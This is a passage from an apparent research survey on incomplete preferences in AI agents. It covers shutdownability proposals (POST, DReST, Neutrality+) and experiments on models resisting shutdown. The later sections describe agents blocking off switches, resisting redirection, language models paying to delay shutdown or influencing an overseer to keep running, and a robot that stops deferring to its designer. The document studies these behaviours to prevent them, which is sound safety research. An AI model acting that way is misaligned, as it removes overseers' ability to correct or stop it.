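*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a version that works better. It builds on a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), under which the agent drops every option that is worse than another, then drops anything tied with an option it has dropped. The second step matters only if the agent's preferences aren't transitive, since in a preorder anything tied with a dominated option is itself dominated. Petersen applies the rule to plans and uses the past only to choose among those that are acceptable now. After the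 rockfall, A is the only acceptable route, so the robot can take it.

Petersen proves that agents following this rule avoid dominated plans under three styles of planning. A naive agent picks an acceptable plan without considering whether it will later abandon it. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent picks a plan and keeps to it, even if it would later prefer to do something else. Under uncertainty, the proof for naive agents assumes that the chance of each event is independent of what the agent plans to do afterwards, but the proof for sophisticated agents doesn't need this assumption.

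### When the robot doesn't know what it will get

Unlike the two-stage trip, most exploration involves chance. Stochastic orderings and averages are two ways to compare gambles, but they leave some disputes about what an agent may choose. Suppose one of two tunnels leads to route A and the other to route B, and the robot can't tell which is which. The left tunnel also passes an area that the robot can map.

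| | If the left tunnel leads to A | If the left tunnel leads to B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | (5, 1) | (2, 4) |
| Robot goes right | (1, 4) | (4, 1) |

In each column, the two results are incomparable. Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, under which an action is permissible if, whatever the state of the world, its result would not be worse than that of any alternative. They apply it only when the agent's action doesn't affect the probabilities of those states. Competitiveness therefore permits the robot to go right.

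The philosopher Caspar Hare has proposed a rival theory, prospectism, which is based on all the coherent ways of completing the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks (5, 1) above (4, 1) and (2, 4) above (1, 4). If the two layouts are equally likely, going left has the higher expected score under every completion, so the robot should go left.

Competitiveness has some appeal for a single trip, because the robot knows that it would have no preference for the left tunnel once it learned the layout. But for an agent that explores repeatedly, going left seems clearly better. Over 100 trips with a new layout each time, always going left yields on average 100 more areas than always going right, and the same number of samples.

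*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) identifies another conflict. Negative Dominance is the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Comparing averages violates this principle, since it ranks a fair coin toss between A and B above C even though neither A nor B is better than C.

The paper proves that, over a rich enough set of outcomes, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence. It recommends exploring theories that give up independence. Designers who did so could no longer rely on the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, which depends on independence.

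### The number of plans

Planning a whole run at once avoids dominated totals, but it can require far more computation than choosing step by step. The standard shortcut, dynamic programming, works backwards and stores only the value of the best continuation from each state. With a partial order, the robot must store every undominated continuation, because it may need any of them.

Suppose the robot takes ten steps, numbered $i=0$ to 9, and chooses either $(2^i,0)$ or $(0,2^i)$ at step $i$. The first choice is between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the last is between (512, 0) and (0, 512). The total for areas is a sum of distinct powers of two, so it can be any whole number $n$ from 0 to 1,023. The total for samples is then $1{,}023-n$.

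The ten choices therefore give 1,024 different totals. None dominates another, because a total with more areas always has fewer samples, so the robot can't discard any plan. With thirty steps, it would have more than a billion undominated totals to compare.

The number of different totals grows more slowly in some tasks. If each of ten steps offers (1, 0) or (0, 1), there are 1,024 sequences of choices but only eleven different totals, from (0, 10) to (10, 0). A robot can also approximate. In the first task, it could group totals into bands of 100 by the number of areas and keep one total from each band. This would leave eleven totals, and every total it discarded would differ from one it kept by at most 99 on each count.

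*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) discusses a related difficulty for agents that don't maximise expected utility. Such agents can avoid dominated strategies by letting their choices depend on parts of the decision tree they can no longer reach, but then they can't use dynamic programming. Jaffray treats the agent at successive times as a series of cooperating selves, and proposes forms of resolute choice that avoid dominated strategies while keeping the computation manageable.

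Bales and colleagues use the point about computation to argue against completeness. They argue that a finite agent can't maintain coherent preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes. This is a good objection if the agent has to form each preference separately, but a short formula can rank infinitely many outcomes, as the sum of areas and samples does.

A formula also makes planning easier. If the robot gives areas and samples fixed positive weights and always takes the option with the higher weighted sum, it never ends with a dominated total in the examples above. It doesn't need to remember refused options or store a list of plans. With equal weights, it takes (3, 0) and then (0, 3) in the two-stage trip. Fixed weights complete the robot's preference ordering, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to change themselves to make their preferences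 more complete.

In the ten-step task, fixed weights do little to help the robot find a balanced plan. If areas have the higher weight, the robot ends with (1,023, 0), and if samples do, it ends with (0, 1,023). With equal weights, all 1,024 plans tie.

### How selection rules affect exploration

After ruling out the dominated plans it can find, the robot still needs a way to choose from the rest. Suppose it is in the middle of a long corridor, with unmapped areas to the west and rocks to sample to the east, and it treats the two directions as incomparable.

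Choosing at random is the simplest solution, but its effect depends on how often the robot chooses. A robot that tosses a coin before every step will typically be only about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps, because it retraces much of its path. If it tosses the coin once and keeps going in that direction, it will be 100 steps away. Tossing the coin again at the start of each trip lets it eventually explore both sides. After five trips, it has a 94 per cent chance of having gone in both directions.

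The robot also has to decide what to choose between. If its list has three almost identical western routes and one eastern route, an equal chance for each route sends it west three times in four. It could avoid this by picking a region first and a route second, much as MAP-Elites picks a cell, but someone then has to define the regions. (Training an agent to choose at random in this way is a separate problem.)

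Keeping to a plan lets the robot travel far enough to find something. Petersen compares the robot to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction may still have been arbitrary.

The drawback is that an exploring robot often finds opportunities it hadn't planned for. It can change course whenever it finds a strictly better plan, which avoids the indecision of tossing a coin at every step. But if no eastern trip is strictly better than the western ones, a robot that switches only to strictly better plans will never go east. This rule therefore suits a single expedition better than a lifetime of exploration, unless the robot sometimes picks a new plan at random.

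*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain similar behaviour in people, who stick with what they have and sometimes put off a choice. The model also explains the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option that dominates it. For example, adding a route that scores (3, 1), which is worse than A but incomparable with B, might make people more likely to choose A. If a robot chose this way, whoever supplied its routes could steer its exploration by adding routes that nobody intended it to take.

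The robot can avoid an arbitrary choice by asking a person, but the wording of the question matters. If it asks which route to take today, the answer decides only that trip and leaves the ordering unchanged. If it asks which route is better and records the answer, it adds a ranking, and transitivity may add others. For example, if it records that A is better than B, it must also rank A+ above B. Each recorded answer can reduce the variety of later trips, because it may make an undominated route dominated.

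A person can reasonably fill what Sen calls a tentative gap. If the gap is assertive, she may be able to tell the robot which way to go, but she can't truthfully say that one way is better. Her time is also limited, so the robot can't ask her about all 523,776 pairs of incomparable totals in the ten-step task. It may also stand idle while it waits for an answer, or learn to avoid unfamiliar places because people take longer to judge them.

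Gathering information has the opposite effect, since it sends the robot towards what it doesn't know. Suppose route A scores (4, 1) for certain, while route B has one area and either four samples or none, with equal probability. On average B scores (1, 2), so the two routes are incomparable. Scouting B first reveals the number of samples but leaves the robot time for one fewer area on whichever route it takes. If it takes B when the samples are there and A when they aren't, it will finish with (0, 4) or (3, 1), for an average of (1.5, 2.5).

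Scouting first is therefore better than going straight to B, but incomparable with going straight to A. So the robot also needs a way to choose whether to scout. If it always scouts when it can't rank its options, it may use up its battery before it surveys anything.

Scouting also can't help when the robot already knows that route A will score (4, 1) and route B will score (1, 4). Nothing it could find on the site would make one route better than the other. It could only learn more about what its designer wants, and she may have no exchange rate between the two scores to give it.

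## Whether a partial order turns back into a scalar objective

A designer who gave the survey robot fixed weights would be choosing to give it a scalar objective. Some argue that this choice makes no difference, because an agent guided by a partial order already has a scalar objective or will end up with one. Their arguments are based on the agent's behaviour, the mathematics of orderings, what the agent could gain by changing its preferences, and how designers train it.

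### A score for any policy

Any deterministic policy maximises the expected value of some function of histories, just as an agent with a scalar objective does. One such function gives a history a score of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 in every environment, and no policy can score more. The score converts into a reward of 0 for each step that follows the policy and −1 for the first step that doesn't.

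The construction is weaker for policies that use chance. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between routes A and B, histories with either route score 1, so always taking A scores just as well.

The argument is valid for deterministic policies, but it proves very little because it applies equally to a robot that always takes route D. The designer's rule excludes that route whenever another is available. A reader's comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* extends the point to rocks and to screwdrivers, which perfectly optimise the transmission of whatever turning force someone applies to them.

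We also can't use the score to predict anything until we know the policy. Suppose the robot takes route A on Monday. One function gives 1 to histories in which it takes A every day, and another gives 1 to histories in which it takes A on Monday and B from then on. Monday's choice fits both. To know which function is right, we would have to know what the robot will do on Tuesday, which is what we wanted to predict. By contrast, we could predict the choice of route E from the fixed goal of maximising areas plus samples.

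Coherence arguments, of which money pumps are the best known, conclude that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or else waste resources. Some people inferred that a sufficiently intelligent agent must pursue a goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed this inference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reply as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history highest.

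In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah adds that a programmer can write an algorithm that selects actions without searching through possible actions and rating their consequences by a simple, explicit function. He still thinks superintelligent systems would probably be goal-directed by default, but for economic reasons, and designers might find other ways to meet those economic needs.

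The *Comment* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah and argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards such behaviour. Whether or not Grace is right, the 0-or-1 score can't supply that pressure, because a robot that already maximises a function of histories, whatever it does, has nothing to correct.

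The claim gains content if the score may depend only on the route the robot ends up with. Suppose the robot strictly prefers A+ (5, 1) to A (4, 1), and a route B+ (1, 5) to B (1, 4). On one day it takes B when A+ is available, and on another it takes A when B+ is available. The designer's rule permits all of this. A score $u$ that the robot always maximised would have to satisfy

$$u(B)\ge u(A^+)>u(A)\ge u(B^+)>u(B),$$

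which is impossible. A function of whole histories avoids the contradiction only because a history can record what else was available.

The 0-or-1 score doesn't establish any of the three kinds of reduction. For a robot that takes A+, it gives A+ a score of 1 and every other route 0. This ties A with D, although the designer's rule ranks A higher, so the score is neither an exact reduction nor a completion. Training needn't have used the score either.

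### Filling in the missing rankings

A theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 is more relevant to the designer's rule. It shows that every partial order can be extended to a complete one that keeps all of its rankings. For a finite list, the proof gives a procedure for constructing the complete order.

1. Pick an unranked pair and rank it either way.
2. Add every ranking that transitivity now requires. If the designer puts A above B, for example, A+ must go above B too.
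3. Repeat until no unranked pairs remain.

The procedure never produces a contradiction. Putting $x$ above $y$ could create a cycle only if the order already ranked $y$ at least as high as $x$, but the procedure only adds a ranking when the pair is unranked.

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives a version for programmers. Wentworth draws an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it, sorts the options so that all the arrows point forwards, and uses each option's position as its score. He calls the result a "weak utility". The original order needn't be transitive. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites a result by Bossert and Suzumura that a complete and transitive extension exists exactly when no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. The three engineers' majority vote on the survey routes contains such a cycle, so it has no such extension.

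The highest-scoring option in any extension is undominated, because any better option would score higher. So on a finite list, some scalar always picks an undominated option, but different scalars can pick different ones. The three scores below all respect every ranking in the designer's rule.

| Score | A+ | A | B | C | D | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas plus samples | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | A+ |
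| Areas plus four times samples | 9 | 8 | 17 | 10 | 5 | B |
| Ten times the smaller count, plus areas and samples | 16 | 15 | 15 | 24 | 12 | C |

If we exclude ties, the partial order on the five routes extends to twelve complete rankings. Six put A+ first, three put B first and three put C first. Picking one of the twelve takes about 3.6 bits of information, none of which comes from the designer's rule.

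Any undominated route comes first in at least one of these extensions, so a single choice of an undominated route always fits one. For that choice, "the robot maximises some extension" is equivalent to "the robot takes an undominated route", which we already knew, so the choice doesn't show that the robot has one of these extensions. Over several choices, the two claims are no longer equivalent. The robot that took B when A+ was available and A when B+ was available never took a dominated route, yet no single extension fits both choices.

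The extension may also fail when outcomes are uncertain, because a score can complete the designer's ordering of routes but contradict her ordering of gambles. The last score in the table puts C first, with 24 points, while an even toss between A and B averages 15. A robot that maximised this score would therefore choose C over the toss, but a designer who compares gambles by their average counts ranks the toss higher. If the extension must be an expected utility that respects both orderings, C never comes first, and the only scores left are those that put A+ or B first.

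Szpilrajn's theorem therefore shows that any partial order can be extended to a complete one, but each extension ranks pairs that the designer left unranked, so it isn't equivalent to the original order. For infinite sets, the extension may also have no numerical score that represents it, as with the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. The usual proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't show how to construct the extension.

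Whether completing a partial order does any harm depends on why some options are unranked. *Why Subagents?* objects that a weak utility treats a missing preference as a hidden one, when some systems do prefer to keep whatever they have. In Sen's terms, a completion can be a reasonable guess if the gap is tentative, meaning the ranking hasn't been settled yet, but it misdescribes an assertive gap, where the options can't be ranked.

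### Committees that bargain

Wentworth proposed modelling such a system as a committee of "subagents" with vetoes instead of using a weak utility, much as in the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, which uses a set of utilities. Such a committee can represent any finite partial order, and the smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension. The survey robot's rule has order dimension two. Wentworth's main example was a financial market, where traders swap goods but the market as a whole doesn't maximise anything.

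In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind and, with David Lorell, wrote *Why not subagents*, which argues that the members would do better to sign a contract that completes their preferences. In the essay's example, John and David share a pizza. John's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 2, 3 and 1, and David's are 1, 2 and 3. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. Someone occasionally offers them a different pizza, and they swap only if both prefer it. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, the pair could get from mushroom to pepperoni via anchovy, and both would prefer the result.

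Giving up both vetoes outright can leave one of the veto holders worse off, so the contract is randomized. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and get one offer, which is pepperoni with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
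| Both give them up | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John gives his up, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |

David would reject the agreement in the middle row because it lowers the chance of anchovy too much. The agreement in the last row leaves that chance unchanged and shifts all the chance of mushroom to pepperoni, so both parties gain.

The argument works whenever the system prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. The essay calls such preferences strongly incomplete. Routes A, A+ and B fit this pattern, which underlies the small-improvement argument. Preferences without the pattern already have a utility function, provided that equal scores can mean either a tie or a missing preference. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because a system with them can gain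 by completing them.

They present this as an outline and list several weaknesses themselves. The argument needs at least these conditions:

1. Whoever makes the contract looks ahead, although the committee doesn't look ahead when it trades.
2. The members agree on how likely each offer is.
3. The system has a real chance of getting both kinds of offer. If nobody ever offered pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, John would give up his veto for nothing.
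4. The members can make a binding contract cheaply and agree on how to divide the gain.
5. Each member cares about averages, since the contract will sometimes leave one of them with a pizza he would have vetoed.

Irreversible changes put the third condition in doubt. One commenter imagines that only John or David can survive, and each wants to be the survivor. Neither would sign a contract under which he might have to die first, since no later trade could bring him back. Exploration can also be irreversible, for example when a robot uses up its battery.

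Most of the dispute concerns the first condition. In his comments on *Why not subagents*, Thornley replies that the gain comes from looking ahead, and an agent can look ahead without completing its preferences. Under his "Caprice Rule", an agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on every utility function and better on one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that starts with mushroom and knows that anchovy will lead to pepperoni can therefore make both swaps without a contract. An agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The argument then applies only when a far-sighted designer or training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

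Wentworth answers that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers it will get. Thornley extends his rule to that case by treating the first choice as a gamble. Suppose the robot can keep A, or take B with a 50% chance of later being offered A+ in exchange. If it would accept the exchange whenever it's offered, taking B yields an average of three areas and 2.5 samples. This is incomparable with A, so keeping A isn't a mistake.

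Another commenter objects that taking B can't turn out worse than keeping A and might turn out better, so the robot should take B. Thornley replies that this principle leads to a cycle. In the robot's case, suppose a coin flip decides each gamble below.

1. B (1, 4) beats a gamble between (1, 3) and A+ (5, 1), since B is better than the first result and incomparable with the second.
2. That gamble beats A (4, 1), since (1, 3) is incomparable with A and A+ is better.
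3. A beats a gamble between (3, 1) and B+ (1, 5).
4. That gamble beats B, which completes the cycle.

An agent with incomplete preferences therefore has a good reason to reject the principle, however natural it sounds for a single choice.

Thornley also shows that a short-sighted agent may gain nothing from a commitment. Suppose the robot can't tell apart two equally common kinds of site. On one, taking B leads to a later chance of A+, and on the other, taking A leads to a later chance of B+. If the robot takes A with probability $p$, the probability that it ends up with a route worse than one it could have had is $0.5p+0.5(1-p)$, which is one half whatever $p$ is.

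If the first kind of site makes up 60 per cent of the total, always taking B lowers that probability to 40 per cent, but it also lowers the average number of samples. A robot that tosses a fair coin between A and B, and makes every later exchange it can, averages 3.1 areas and 2.4 samples, whereas one that always takes B averages 3.4 areas and 2.2 samples. The two results are incomparable because each is better on one measure and worse on the other.

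These replies show that an agent can avoid waste without completing its preferences, but not that it would resist completing them. Thornley concedes that turning a gap into a strict preference wouldn't lead the agent to do anything it now disprefers, so it may be indifferent to the change. He calls this a problem he hasn't solved. One commenter suspects that his rule gradually fills the gaps anyway, since each option turned down restricts later choices.

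*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this worry "trammelling" and sets limits on it for agents that follow the paper's decision rule and don't know the full structure of the choices ahead. If no new options appear, the agent's behaviour never fills any gaps in its preferences. If new options do appear, its behaviour can fill some gaps, but the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how many. An agent that does know what lies ahead behaves predictably once it has chosen a plan, like Petersen's mule, but it may choose a different plan next time.

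The bargaining argument applies only to systems that meet its conditions, and it shows that those systems complete their partial order. The odds of the offers and the way the members bargain determine which completion results, so here too the extra rankings come from outside the original order.

### Training on a single number

Most learning systems improve by adjusting their parameters to lower a single number, the loss, or to raise a single reward. That number ranks possible settings of the parameters. The trained agent may rank its own options differently, so the training method doesn't imply that the agent's purpose is to lower or raise that number.

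The two rankings can have different structures, because a network trained on a scalar loss can learn incomplete preferences. Suppose the survey robot's designer trains a network to compare two routes and give one of three answers: the first is better, the second is better, or neither is. The loss for each pair is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. If $q$ is 0.9 for all ten pairs, the average loss is about 0.105, and if $q$ is 0.99, it is about 0.010. The loss approaches its minimum of zero as the network learns the designer's rule exactly, including the answer "neither" for A and B. The robot could use this network to discard dominated routes and then choose at random among the rest.

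The inference is more plausible when the designer rewards the robot directly for each route, for instance with one point per area and one per sample. Even then the result depends on which choices come up in training. If training includes only the five pairs that the designer's rule ranks, these three policies all earn the maximum reward:

- take the route with the higher sum of areas and samples;
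- take the route with the higher score when each sample counts as four areas;
- take the better route if one dominates, and otherwise toss a coin.

When the robot faces a new choice between A and C, the first policy picks A, the second picks C, and the third picks either with equal probability. The reward is higher for A (5) than for C (4), but the robot has had no chance to learn this. Other features of training, such as network design, will affect which policy it learns.

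If A and C often come up together, the third policy averages 4.5 points when it could average 5, and training will tend to correct it. *Why not subagents* mentions gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters, as one process that could complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. This pressure exists wherever training covers a choice and the reward distinguishes the options. *Why Subagents?* observes that selection pressures usually neither favour nor penalise preferences that depend on a system's past, but a reward attached to each route penalises some gaps even when they cause no waste.

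Making the rewards equal doesn't fully solve this. The plain sum gives A and B five points each, so training doesn't favour either. But A+ earns six, so training favours A+ over B, a pair the designer also left unranked. No reward for single routes can tie B with both A and A+ while ranking A+ above A. A designer who wants to leave both pairs unranked has to reward something other than single routes, such as the pattern of choices over several runs. Researchers have trained agents to show incomplete preferences this way.

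Training an agent on a scalar therefore establishes only the weakest kind of reduction, that a scalar was part of the process. It doesn't establish that the trained agent ranks everything, but someone could test that with small improvements, as proposed for the agents on the island.

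## Differences from agents with a fixed goal

Suppose the survey robot still has gaps in its ranking after training, so that it follows the designer's rule and ranks nothing else. Some researchers want agents like this because they may be easier to shut down than agents with a fixed goal. Whether they are depends on which options the gaps fall between.

### Stopping and changing course

A fixed goal may or may not have an endpoint. A robot that maximises areas plus samples has a reason to continue as long as anything is left on the site. A robot whose only goal is to reach its charging dock has an endpoint, but it may keep acting after it arrives because it is not certain that it has docked. If it is 99 per cent sure, and checking the connection again would raise that to 99.9 per cent, checking raises its expected score by 0.009. It will check again unless checking also lowers its score in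 some way.

The designer's rule names no endpoint, but that doesn't make the robot willing to stop. Suppose it has a total of (4, 1) and enough charge to map one more area. Going on gives (5, 1), which dominates (4, 1), so the rule excludes stopping. Stopping becomes permissible if the designer adds a criterion on which going on does worse, such as the charge left in the battery. (The aspiration-based agents of Dima and colleagues are different again, since they have nothing more to gain once their expected totals lie inside the target region.)

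Redirection works in a similar way. Suppose the robot plans to take route A+, which scores (5, 1), and an operator tells it to take B, which scores (1, 4). A robot that maximises the sum would lose a point by obeying, so it has a reason to resist. A robot that follows the designer's rule has no such reason, because A+ and B are incomparable under that rule. But if the operator asks for A or D, it has as much reason to resist as the maximiser does, because both are worse than A+. It tolerates a correction only if the new route isn't ranked below the planned one, and an operator who has found a mistake in the ordering may need the robot to take a route that is ranked lower.

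Even where the robot tolerates a correction, it may still resist it. Suppose the robot would lose one area by resisting the switch to B, leaving it with (4, 1). That is still incomparable with (1, 4), so the rule permits the robot to resist despite the loss. A small loss, like a small bonus, can't settle a choice between incomparable options. An agent therefore needs some further principle to reliably accept shutdown.

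### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The most developed proposal is for the agent to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths, where length is the time until the agent shuts down. The agent still has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

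"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it would always choose $X$ over $Y$, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This definition alone doesn't distinguish a tie from an incomparable pair. A slight improvement to one option would break a tie, but under POST the agent still has no preference between a short run and a long one when the short run is slightly improved, so the two are incomparable.

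POST compares two runs only if they have the same length, just as MAP-Elites compares two solutions only if they are in the same cell. It excludes the worse of the two runs. If more than one length is available, no run is best overall, and no single number reproduces the ordering exactly. POST therefore passes all three tests for a directional structure.

The proposal responds to theorems by Thornley and by Nate Soares and colleagues, which suggest that agents will often have a reason to prevent or cause their own shutdown. The theorems assume that the agent has complete preferences. Such an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better by staying on, and will try to get the button pressed if it expects to do better by shutting down. The only other possibility is an exact tie, which a slight change in its prospects would break.

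An older proposal, utility indifference, keeps the agent indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run by adding a correction to its utility whenever its prospects change. Thornley and colleagues object that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to keep its shutdown mechanism working.

To train a POST agent, they group runs through the same environment into a series. On the $i$th run, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

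$$r(c)=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length. They call this Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, the first run's coins count in full. The second run's coins are multiplied by about 0.95 if the agent repeats the first length and about 1.05 if it switches. The agent has no memory of earlier runs, so it can't alternate on purpose. If it collects everything available, choosing the same length both times earns 1.95, while tossing a fair coin each time earns 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward picks each length equally often and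 collects as much as possible in whichever length it picks. This scalar reward depends on the pattern of choices over several runs, so it can leave gaps in the agent's preferences that a reward for single runs would fill.

They tested it on simple agents that move around a small grid collecting coins. In the main example a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent moves onto a button that delays shutdown. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. They scored agents on two measures:

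- neutrality, the entropy $-\sum_l \Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l)$ of the lengths the agent chooses, which is 1 for an even choice between two lengths and 0 for a certain one;
- usefulness, the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins.

| Training reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
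|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. Both kinds of agent learned at about the same speed.

The usefulness score doesn't reflect what an agent gives up by choosing evenly between the lengths. Such an agent averages 2.5 per run, ignoring discounting, when it could have had 3, but its usefulness is still perfect because it collects the best coin for each length. Thornley and colleagues define usefulness this way on purpose, since scoring total coins would favour agents that prefer long runs.

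Dividing by $m$ also requires the designer to know what the agent could have achieved. In tests that left out this step and varied the value of one coin, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. However, an agent that chooses one length 89 per cent of the time still scores 0.5, and that is a fairly lopsided choice.

### From random choice to accepting shutdown

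Thornley and colleagues argue that a POST agent won't resist shutdown, although its random choice between short and long runs might suggest that it would do so half the time. Outside a gridworld, they say, an agent's actions rarely determine when it shuts down and only change the probabilities of shutdown at different times.

1. The agent has no preference between runs of different lengths.
2. An agent with no preference between two results won't pay to make one of them more likely.
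3. Resisting shutdown always costs something. For each way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good whatever the length turns out to be, and better for at least one length.
4. So the agent allows shutdown.

The second step supplies the principle that the survey robot lacked. Violating it would be like choosing to decide by coin toss and then paying to bias the coin. Thornley and colleagues expect training to discourage such waste, but they call the argument somewhat speculative. The third step fails if some way of resisting requires no sacrifice or is worth doing for other reasons.

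Follow-up work states the resulting behaviour more exactly. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, call it Neutrality+. Suppose the agent's options could all lead to the same $n$ lengths. Each option $X$ gets the score

$$S(X)=u_1(X)+u_2(X)+\cdots+u_n(X),$$

where $u_i(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given that the run has the $i$th length. The agent always takes an option with a higher score over one with a lower score. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. Suppose the survey robot cares about areas alone, and blocking its off switch would take enough time to cost it one area.

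| | Chance of a short run | Areas if short | Areas if long | Expected areas | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| Block the switch | 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

A robot that maximises expected areas blocks the switch, while one that follows Neutrality+ leaves it alone. Cullen and colleagues compare an agent that follows Neutrality+ to an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chances of shutdown.

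In practice, the agent's partial order has very few gaps. Almost anything a robot does leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so nearly all its options share the same set of possible lengths, and Neutrality+ ranks those options by a single number. The number isn't an expected utility, because the ranking can violate independence. Suppose we mix each option in the table half and half with a gamble that gives an even chance of a short run with ten areas and a long run with none. The sums become 12 for leaving the switch alone and about 14.6 for blocking it, which reverses the ranking.

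Neutrality+ doesn't extend to other kinds of correction either. If an operator changes the robot's aims mid-run, the robot will probably do worse by its present aims however long the run lasts, so it has a reason to prevent the change. To avoid that resistance, the operator would have to shut the robot down before changing its aims.

### Tests on larger models

The first experiments used agents that store a separate policy for every situation. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The DReST agents, trained with two standard learning algorithms, scored about 0.75 on both neutrality and usefulness. They were more useful than agents trained on the ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with one algorithm and 18 per cent with the other, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

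In a later write-up, *towards shutdownable agents*, the same team reports on training two language models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the 2,048 written training prompts offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. After training, both models split their choices on new tasks almost evenly between the good short run and the good long run.

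A second test examined resistance to shutdown more directly. Each of 500 prompts offered the model a way to make shutdown more likely to come later. Choosing it raised the expected score but lowered the score for any given length of time before shutdown, as blocking the switch did for the robot. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each answer.

| Model | Mean probability of paying to delay shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
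|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, then 0.30 | 59%, then 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42, then 0.23 | 53%, then 0% |

The models had seen no gambles in training, so the shift is generalisation, but it is incomplete because Neutrality+ implies a probability of zero. An agent that faced ten such choices and independently paid with probability 0.3 in each would have only about a 3 per cent chance of never paying. But an agent that always gave its most likely answer would almost never pay.

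Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. When delaying shutdown improved the score for every length, Qwen favoured delaying it, as Neutrality+ requires. Llama was still reluctant, so it may have learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general. An operator might welcome that aversion just as much, but the theory about same-length preferences doesn't explain it. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep it running, and training cut how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent.

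### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses incomplete preferences for a different purpose. In its model, a robot helps a human and has to learn her preferences from her choices. The robot can act immediately, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she can let it proceed or switch it off.

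Problems arise when a designer has to choose between options that she can't rank. Suppose the survey robot's designer chooses between routes A and B using whatever weight on areas comes to mind that day. She picks A if the weight is above one half and B if it is below. She always picks A over D. A robot that fits one utility function to these choices will treat her switches between A and B as errors. If it is also certain of the utility it has learned, it will conclude that its own judgement is more reliable than hers and never defer to her.

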